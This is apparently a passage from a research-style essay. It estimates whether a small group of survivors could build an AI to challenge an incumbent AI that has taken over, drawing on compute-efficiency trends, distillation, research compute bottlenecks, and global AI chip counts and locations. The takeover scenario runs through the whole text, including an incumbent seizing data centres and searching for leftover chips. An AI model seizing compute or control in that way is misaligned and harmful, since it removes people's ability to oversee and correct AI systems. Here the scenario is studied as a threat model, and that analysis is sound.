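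The measured rate of efficiency improvement can be high even when nobody is inventing anything. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only built bigger ones. Each new model would show a larger efficiency gain over an LSTM of the same size, but no gain over the 2018 Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at the smallest sizes, around 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 was only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a similar period.

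This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement at full size. The LSTM runs used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the trend by about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out data and post-training, and the total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

Survivors could still benefit from the gains that Gundlach and colleagues describe. One H100 running for a year at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the size at which they estimate the full 3,360-fold gain. A group with a few good chips could therefore use the Transformer to nearly the same advantage as a company did in 2023. It couldn't use improvements that help only at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if future progress is mostly of that kind, AI abilities would stop rising soon after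 compute stopped growing, although researchers might then turn to getting more out of small runs.

Small models have improved greatly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models from late 2022 to early 2025. The smallest training run sufficient for a modest score on a broad multiple-choice exam shrank 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. At the frontier, however, the researchers attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance to the amount of compute.

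This is compatible with the finding that small runs gain little, because the two studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the model and its training method. The models that Mertens and colleagues compared also benefited from better data, fine-tuning for particular skills and, in some cases, a stronger model to learn from. A small training run can gain a great deal from those even if it gains little from new designs.

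### What the rates imply over ten years

A model that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today, a few times the 10<sup>26</sup> that the largest runs have probably passed, would occupy 40,000 H100s for a year at 40 percent of their top speed. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year, it will be 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> FLOP after *t* years.

| Fall each year | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
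|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 3 times | 5.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP |
| 10 times | 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 5.0 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 5.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | 4.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP |

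If the compute requirement fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for five years, the run would still occupy 3,800 H100s for a year. At a factor of 3 a year, it would occupy about 160. At 10, a single H100 could do the arithmetic in five months, and at 20, in under five days. Serious researchers have proposed rates spanning this whole range, so we can't tell from the evidence whether a group would need a data centre or one chip.

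The table applies only to an ability that some model already has. It can't give the compute needed for an AI that could challenge the incumbent, because there is no starting compute figure to divide.

The ten-year column also shows that the higher rates can't continue for long. If the requirement fell 20-fold a year, after ten years an H100 could finish the whole training run in about a tenth of a second. The run would use 4.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, which is enough to train a model with a million weights on eight million tokens (perhaps 60 books), by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. The model would have less than a hundredth as many weights as the smallest GPT-2. It is very hard to believe that anything so small could hold the knowledge and skills of a leading 2026 model.

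Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimates how far the compute requirement could fall. It compares a future model trained with 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of a human lifetime, which suggests room for at least five orders of magnitude of improvement. It then adds four to ten more, because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible learning method. The midpoint of the total range is 12 orders of magnitude, which would put the minimum at around 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. If the requirement falls 20-fold each year, a model that needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would reach that minimum in seven to eight years. At the cautious end of the range, nine orders of magnitude, the minimum would be around 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and the model would reach it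 in about five years.

Progress would probably slow well before then, because many of the known gains, such as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, can happen only once. Another was the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this move was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute. Byrnes points out that gains from better use of hardware are also limited, since chip utilization can't exceed 100% and a stored number can't take up less than one bit. Gundlach is more hopeful about methods, and thinks small training runs might still become several orders of magnitude more efficient, especially if somebody finds a new design.

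The fastest rates also come from short periods. Most of Scher's trend lines cover less than two years, and many begin soon after a model first reached a score, when the easiest ways to reduce compute are still available, so a 16-fold fall in the first year doesn't imply a similar fall in the tenth year.

### Learning from a stronger model

Some of the fastest catch-up progress comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example cited in Ho's review, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

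For general-purpose models the saving is smaller. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Ability also falls if the student is too small. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a range of smaller ones. On a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 percent. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth of ability.

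Other parts of catch-up progress don't require a stronger model to learn from. Survivors could use published methods and filtered datasets if they had copies. The measurements by Patel and Han and from the GPT-2 contest exclude training on a stronger model's outputs, and both show the compute requirement falling by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The single scale of ability gives a factor of about 6 a year with known distilled models left out, but it may still include some because developers often don't disclose whether they used another model's outputs.

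Survivors who had a copy of a good open-weight model could use it to train a smaller model that runs on poorer hardware, a process called distillation. They would lose little by not having the best commercial models, since Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the leading open-weight models had trailed them by an average of four months that year. But if the survivors' goal was to match the 2026 standard, their copy would already meet it, and distillation would only give them a version that takes less compute to run.

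To go beyond the best stored model, the group would need a stronger teacher, and the only one left might be the incumbent. The group could still have its stored model write practice problems and check the answers, which would help most in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can test whether an answer is right. In other subjects, it would have to rely on better methods and data of its own. The rows for 1.6 and 3 times a year are therefore more realistic for the group than the row for 20, and even those rates depend on somebody continuing to make discoveries at the pace of the past decade.

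## Can methods keep improving without large computers to test them on?

Researchers achieved past rates of algorithmic progress while their computers were getting bigger every year. Survivors would have at best a fixed number of chips on which to test every new idea. Their progress would depend on how large an experiment must be to give useful results.

### Methods that only help large models

A team at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) studied this question in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), and *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) described the results for Epoch AI's newsletter. The team calls an advance compute-independent if it saves compute in both small and large models, and compute-dependent if it saves a lot of compute in large models but does little for small ones or makes them worse.

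The team sorted past advances by comparing successive versions of GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and other model families, noting which methods appeared at every size and which only in the largest models. It used published results to estimate how much compute the methods saved. Then it trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million weights, and measured how many training steps each method saved. In the table, 2 means the method halved the compute needed, and a figure below 1 means it increased the compute needed.

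| Method | Type | Saving estimated from publications | Measured, 50 million weights | Measured, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the model for each token) | Dependent | 7 to 11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
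| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a better way to encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps numbers inside the model in a steady range) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention (moves less data around the chip) | Independent | 1, but runs 2 to 4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
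| The last three together | Independent | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Josephson concludes that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. He suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99 percent of the total saving so far. If he is right, a group with a few chips would be limited to the small improvements at the bottom of the table.

In the experiments, neither of the compute-dependent methods beat the plain model at either size, so the evidence for their large savings comes from other people's results. The methods did little harm only at the larger size, which was roughly double the smaller. The combined saving from the compute-independent methods fell by half between the two sizes, so it is doubtful that they are independent of compute.

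The answer also depends on what counts as a large computer. Sanderson and colleagues based their figure for the Transformer on the 2017 paper that introduced it, in which the bigger model took 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to train. One H100 could do that in about 16 hours. Sanderson and colleagues accept that researchers may often discover a compute-dependent method in a small experiment and see its full value only later. Josephson reports a similar objection from Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though the world's compute now allows fewer runs at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most outsiders have.

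### The compute behind past discoveries

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett, who works at the same institute as Soares, tried to measure how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations. These innovations went into the initial training of two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the FLOP of all the experiments reported in the original paper and the speed of the hardware used.

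About half of the 36 innovations could have been developed on eight or fewer H100s, and about half with no more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The experiments in the Transformer paper used about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and ran on eight old chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they rearranged existing calculations without changing the result. Some of these nine still required many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of splitting a training run across machines, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

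These figures probably understate the compute a small group would need to develop new methods. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed ones, the earlier projects that each innovation built on, and many of the later tests at full size. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. Barnett expects that people under a strict limit would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small machines.

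The compute used to develop an innovation rose 2.5-fold a year, among innovations that took a meaningful amount. The price of chips per unit of speed fell only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more on each discovery. They may have done so because they could afford to, or because discoveries that needed little compute were running out. If the trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will need 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would take 16 H100s five years. Survivors would be starting from the methods of 2026 or later, so if the second explanation is right, they would have fewer discoveries left that they could make with little compute.

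### Can more thinking replace chips?

A group with few chips could try to make up for the shortage by designing its experiments more carefully and running only the best ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. A taxi firm needs one driver for each car, and extra drivers are no use without extra cars, so the elasticity between drivers and cars is about zero. Inputs that can easily replace each other, such as gas and electric heating, have an elasticity well above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits the whole project, however much there is of the other.

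Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity between research compute and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using data from 2014 to 2024. Their model of research effort is a standard one:

effort = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Here *K* is research compute, *L* is researchers' labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the two inputs start out equal in size and weight, and a disaster destroys 99 percent of the compute but spares every researcher. Effort falls to 35 percent of its old level if σ is 2.58, and to 2 percent if σ is 0.5. If AI assistants then multiply the researchers' labour by 100, effort rises to 32 times its old level when σ is 2.58 but stays at 2 percent when σ is 0.5.

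Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ was 2.58, and their second was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first estimate measures the input as compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, as happens when buyers can replace one input with another. The second estimate measures the input as experiments close to the size of a company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, so they apparently couldn't use more researchers instead.

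Neither result is solid, partly because there are only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also doubtful, because accounting for the size of the biggest models should not have changed it if it were correct. Whitfill and Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realize, and called for experiments to settle it.

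The second estimate is less discouraging for survivors than it looks, because it concerns experiments that are large compared with the model a company wants to build. If a group has 16 chips and only wants the best model those chips can train, it can run plenty of experiments near that size. It would struggle to develop methods for a model a thousand times larger.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if experiments were the only input that mattered. They assume that

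d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>

where *A* is the efficiency of the methods, *E* is the compute available for experiments, λ is how strongly progress responds to that compute, and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the long run, halving the growth of compute then halves the rate of progress. If compute stops growing altogether, progress continues but gets slower and slower, with each doubling of efficiency taking 2<sup>β</sup> times as long as the one before. For β = 1, a group that doubled its efficiency in the first year would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. Whitfill and colleagues chose this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they say that it is open to dispute.

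### What programmers have achieved on eight chips

The public contest to train a small GPT-2 model is the closest thing to a real test, because entrants have to use the same eight H100s every year. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025 and 2 minutes 20 seconds later that year. lzwjava's machine-written note on the contest's code, *NanoGPT Speedrun*, puts the current record at under 90 seconds, a 30-fold improvement over early 2024 with no extra hardware.

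The record fell 15-fold in about a year and has only halved since. Some of the early gains came from methods already published elsewhere, such as rotary embeddings. A surviving group could get such gains once, by applying all the published methods to its own model, but would then have to find new ideas itself.

AI systems can already do some of this work. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two AI agents, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. Entrants could change only the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, and both beat the human record of 2,990 steps. The better one reached 2,930, a 2 percent improvement. This took 14,000 hours of chip time on H200s, a version of the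 H100 with more memory, so a group with 16 of them could have done the same in just over a month. The gain was small for 10,000 runs, although the human contestants had already found the easy improvements.

A trick that works on a tiny model won't help survivors much if it fails on a bigger one. Gundlach warns that the contest misses effects that depend on size and that some entrants exploit quirks of the benchmark. But Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy as saying that many of the improvements in nanochat, his low-cost replacement for the full-size GPT-2, came from the contest. A nanochat run takes about three hours on eight H100s, around a hundred times as long as a record contest run, so those tricks still work with that much more compute.

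Contestants developed an optimizer called Muon, and in 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified form of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights. Moonshot had to add a correction because training became unstable at large sizes, a problem that nobody would have noticed on eight chips. So a small group can discover a method that works for very large models, but may not be able to tell that it works or fix what goes wrong.

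### Many AI assistants and few chips

Survivors with a good stored model could use it as a new source of labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may have contributed to the increase by choosing more suitable tasks. Success also varied a lot with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those writing complex code for running models.

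This suggests that assistants could take over much of a small group's routine work of running experiments, but judgement about which experiments to run is harder to replace. The OpenAI staff interviewed for the report criticized the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. However, they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so this may be changing.

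OpenAI's agents work with an enormous stock of chips. In an earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI calls compute "another gating factor for progress" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, but so had the supply of chips. In August, security restrictions cut the computing power for OpenAI's most advanced class of models by 59 percent. Within a week researchers had found other uses for most of the freed chips, so they evidently had more experiments in mind than chips to run them on.

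Google DeepMind's evidence gives less support to the idea that AI labour is enough. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the lab's progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code. The lab attributed one unusually good model to more compute and investment. This fits a low elasticity, in which extra labour achieves little without extra chips. But people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, so a shortage of human attention, rather than of chips, may have limited progress. The News International reported a more positive view from Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, who in late November called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains.

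The best evidence of a real speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they had historically on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The Rundown AI points out that this was not a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had plenty of chips, so the result can't show what the same assistants would achieve with few chips.

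AI assistants also use chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, enough to rent 33 H100s around the clock at about $3 per chip per hour, the rate for Karpathy's run. List prices include a profit margin, so the real number of chips is smaller, but one researcher's assistants might still occupy a large part of a 16-chip group's hardware. Holding a stored model with 500 billion uncompressed weights in memory would take thirteen of the sixteen chips, leaving three for experiments.

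Adding more assistants also brings diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work in parallel, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that the difficulty of dividing up the work and combining the results might hold back even millions of virtual researchers.

### What 16, 1,000 or 100,000 chips might allow

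Nobody has measured how fast methods would improve at these three sizes, so the estimates below are inferences from the evidence above. The table shows how many research projects each stock of H100-equivalents could support in a year if every chip ran experiments constantly at 40 percent of its top speed. FlashAttention, at 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, is the example of a fairly modest past project.

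| H100-equivalents | FLOP per year | Projects like FlashAttention | Projects of the size Barnett projects for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 300 | One every five years |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | About 20,000 | About 13 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> | About 2 million | About 1,300 |

With 16 chips, a group could probably keep improving small models, but slowly. Each test of an idea at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, about a two-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, would take 18 days. The contest record has halved since January 2025, but with many contributors and an active field to borrow from, and a few isolated people would probably do worse. A total saving of 2 to 10 times over a decade seems plausible, on top of whatever they gained at the start by applying published methods.

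With a thousand chips, the group could finish the same test in about seven hours, and so could check which of its small-scale discoveries still worked at a useful size. If it had enough capable researchers, human or artificial, it might match the lower measured rates of progress, around 1.6 times a year, for several years. After that it would probably slow down, because it could not keep making its experiments larger.

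A group with 100,000 chips would more likely be short of people and ideas than of chips. Its methods could possibly become 2 or 3 times better each year at first, particularly if AI assistants can supply research judgement as well as code. It would still be unable to develop methods that only help in runs above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

All of these estimates assume gradual improvement, and a single discovery could make them wrong. Sixteen H100s could repeat every experiment in the Transformer paper in under two hours. The difficulty in 2017 was knowing which experiments to run, and a small group might not find another idea as important even in fifty years.

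## How many AI chips exist, and where are they?

The number of chips survivors end up with, whether 16, 1,000 or 100,000, depends on how many exist and how many the incumbent misses. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 21 million H100s. By December 2026, the figure was probably near 50 million. A few American companies own most of this computing power, but others own the equivalent of millions of H100s.

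### Counting chips from revenue

Chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates the numbers largely from money. For Nvidia, the researchers start with the revenue that the company reports from data-centre computing. They divide it among chip models with the help of Nvidia's remarks to investors and outside analysts' reports, then divide each share by the price of the chip. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $23.3 billion on the B300, one of Nvidia's newer models, at about $43,000 each:

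$23.3 billion / $43,000 ≈ 540,000 chips.

A B300 can do about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

The researchers estimate the number of Google's chips similarly, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. They are most confident in the Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed total shipments for its two main recent generations, and least confident in the Amazon figures, which rely on indirect evidence. Most of their ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

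The database covers chips from five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It counts all delivered chips, including some not yet installed, and doesn't subtract retired ones. Retirements make little difference so far, because about two thirds of the computing power that existed at the end of 2025 had shipped that year.

### From 15 million to about 50 million

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The sales table from later that month adds up to about 18 million, but it includes only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's sales in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* implies sales of 4.5 million for the whole quarter, bringing the year-end total to about 21 million. The chart is not a strong source by itself, but Epoch AI's *Diversion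 and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, gives a similar figure of roughly 20 million for late 2025, but it counts physical chips rather than H100-equivalents. The two figures are close because old and new chips happened to average around one H100-equivalent each at the end of 2025. An A100, the model before the H100, counts as about a third of an H100-equivalent, and a B200 counts as 2.5.

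A figure for today has to include everything sold since. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. If sales continued to grow at the newer rate from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, the next three quarters would have added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million:

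21 + 5.7 + 7.1 + 9.0 ≈ 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026.

A second method also gives 43 million. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated in November that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The sales table gives 16.5 million for the end of September 2025, and multiplying that by 2.6 gives 43 million. Two more months of sales would bring the total to about 50 million.

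This is an extrapolation, and growth may have slowed. Epoch AI found signs of a slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a pause between generations of chips. The total would now be just under 40 million if sales had stayed at their late-2025 level, but that seems too low. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in one quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before.

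H100-equivalents also understate the growth in capacity to run finished models. Li estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold over the year, using an index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as chip speed. Survivors who only wanted to run a stored model would benefit from that larger increase.

### Owners, users and locations

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of domestic chip production and found that, since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*,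 2026).

The 71 and 72 percent cover different sets of chips, because American companies often build data centres abroad and some of the chips in the United States belong to companies outside the top five. The country figures are less reliable than they look, because chips can cross borders without accurate paperwork. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for China are lower bounds because they include only verified AI systems.

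The companies that train the best-known models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
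| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 29 percent of the stock at the time. The other chips did work such as choosing advertisements or serving cloud customers, but most of them could also run or train a language model.

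AI chips can be rented because they can be used remotely. Lennart Heim, who studies AI and computing policy, pointed out on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company barred from buying chips by export controls can log in to a data centre in another country. After a takeover, a developer that had rented a million chips would lose access to all of them once the incumbent controlled the network or the cloud company, whereas a technician with keys to a small server room might have a few dozen. Anyone building a rival AI would therefore need physical access to chips and a way to power them, which data on chip ownership and use doesn't measure directly.

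Large sites would be easy to find. Epoch AI estimates that the biggest data centre in September 2024, Colossus 1, had 100,000 H100-equivalents, and that the record has been doubling every seven months. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of a data centre roughly doubles that, so a site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as 110,000 American homes. A server with eight H100s needs about 11 kilowatts, including cooling, about as much as an electric shower.

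An incumbent would probably be running on some of the large sites and would want to take over the rest, so survivors would more likely get their chips from the remaining 29 percent.

### A smaller share of a much larger stock

The share of chips outside the five companies has been falling, but the number has gone up. In early 2024, the world had about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and owners other than those five had 37 percent of them. By the end of 2025, they had only 29 percent of 21 million:

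0.37 × 2.5 million ≈ 0.9 million

0.29 × 21 million ≈ 6.1 million

These other owners had more than six times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as in early 2024, even though the five big companies had been buying faster. If an incumbent had seized everything the five companies owned and missed one chip in a thousand elsewhere, it would have left about 900 H100-equivalents in early 2024 and 6,100 at the end of 2025.

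The 6.1 million include SpaceXAI's chips, which are in some of the largest data centres in the world, and those of specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which also run big sites. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has a large "Other" category for owners that are not big cloud companies, leading developers or Chinese customers. This would include universities, government laboratories and ordinary businesses with a few servers. A university cluster might have several hundred chips in a shared building.

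Epoch AI doesn't break the category down by size, and its separate list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's computing power. So there is no good public estimate of how many chips are in clusters of, say, fewer than a thousand. An incumbent could presumably get a better estimate from the manufacturers' and shippers' records.

Those records would be least useful for smuggled chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total.

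The researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. This gave a central estimate of 530,000. They then multiplied the number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. The two estimates agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about unobserved trade, and many of the allegations remain unproven in court.

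Some of these chips are in large batches. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could later catalogue only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Other deals were much smaller. One involved a college student with six A100s, and in 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, many of whom sold a few dozen chips a month. A seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. At least some smuggled chips are therefore in clusters of a size that a group of survivors might use, and the documents showing where they went are false or missing.

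### Gaming cards and home computers

These totals exclude gaming cards, although some can run or train small models. Manufacturers have sold roughly 30 to 40 million desktop graphics cards a year. If 2 to 5 percent of them had at least 24 gigabytes of memory, as the RTX 4090 does, five years of sales would include 3 to 10 million such cards. The percentages are guesses, so the true number could lie outside this range.

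Some ordinary computers can hold large models without a separate graphics card. Recent Macs, for instance, let the graphics processor use the computer's main memory. Apple sells around 20 million Macs a year, and if one in fifty had 64 gigabytes of memory or more, five years of sales would add another 2 million machines. These Macs are slower than a good gaming card but can hold a bigger model.

All this hardware has much less computing power than the data centres. At the speed Byrnes used for the RTX 4090, twelve cards match one H100. Five million such cards would equal about 400,000 H100s, under 1 percent of the world's current stock of AI chips. But they are in millions of homes, so an incumbent that wanted to collect them all would have to search far more places than one that only wanted the chips in data centres.

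### How many chips an incumbent might miss

Even a very thorough search could miss a useful number of chips. The table shows how many would remain at different survival rates, using the January figure, the end-of-2025 total, the current extrapolation and a mid-range guess for gaming cards.

| Fraction missed | Of 15 million H100-equivalents | Of 21 million | Of 50 million | Of 5 million gaming cards |
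|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 cards |
| One in 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 5,000 | 500 cards |
| One in 1 million | 15 | 21 | 50 | 5 cards |

An incumbent could miss no more than one in 50,000 of today's H100-equivalents if it wanted to leave fewer than 1,000 worldwide, and only about one in 3 million to leave fewer than 16. Sixteen H100-equivalents also take up less space than they used to. A single server with eight B200s provides 20, so one overlooked server could supply the smallest of the three groups considered earlier. About fifty would supply the group with 1,000.

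Chip survival would be less regular than the table makes it look, because chips in the same building tend to be found or missed together. An average of 15 surviving chips could mean a 1 percent chance that somebody keeps a cluster of 1,500 and a 99 percent chance that nobody keeps any. The total also doesn't show how the surviving chips are distributed. Fifty thousand chips in one overlooked data centre would support a serious research programme, but if they were spread over thousands of server rooms on several continents, each group might have no more than eight.

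Scattered chips are less useful because chips have to exchange data to work on the same model. Thirteen H100s in one room can run the 500-billion-weight model from the first worked example, each passing its results to the next over fast cables. The same chips in thirteen different houses would spend most of their time waiting for data. Training is harder still, because the simplest method requires the chips to exchange an update for every weight after each step. For that model, sending one full update would take 20 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, and 22 hours over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Researchers have ways to send much less data, but even with these, chips spread across houses don't match a data centre.

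Survivors could also bring scattered chips together, since a server with eight of them fits in a van. The chips' owners would have to find one another without using any network the incumbent was watching, and every trip would give it another chance to notice them.

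## How long would surviving chips work, and could new ones be made?

A group that gathered some chips would have to make them last, because it almost certainly couldn't make more. Records from training runs and supercomputers suggest that between 3 and 10 percent of data-centre chips would fail permanently each year, at least while they were fairly new. There is very little evidence about chips older than seven or eight years. Rebuilding the chipmaking industry would probably take decades, even if nobody interfered.

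### Most failures don't kill the chip

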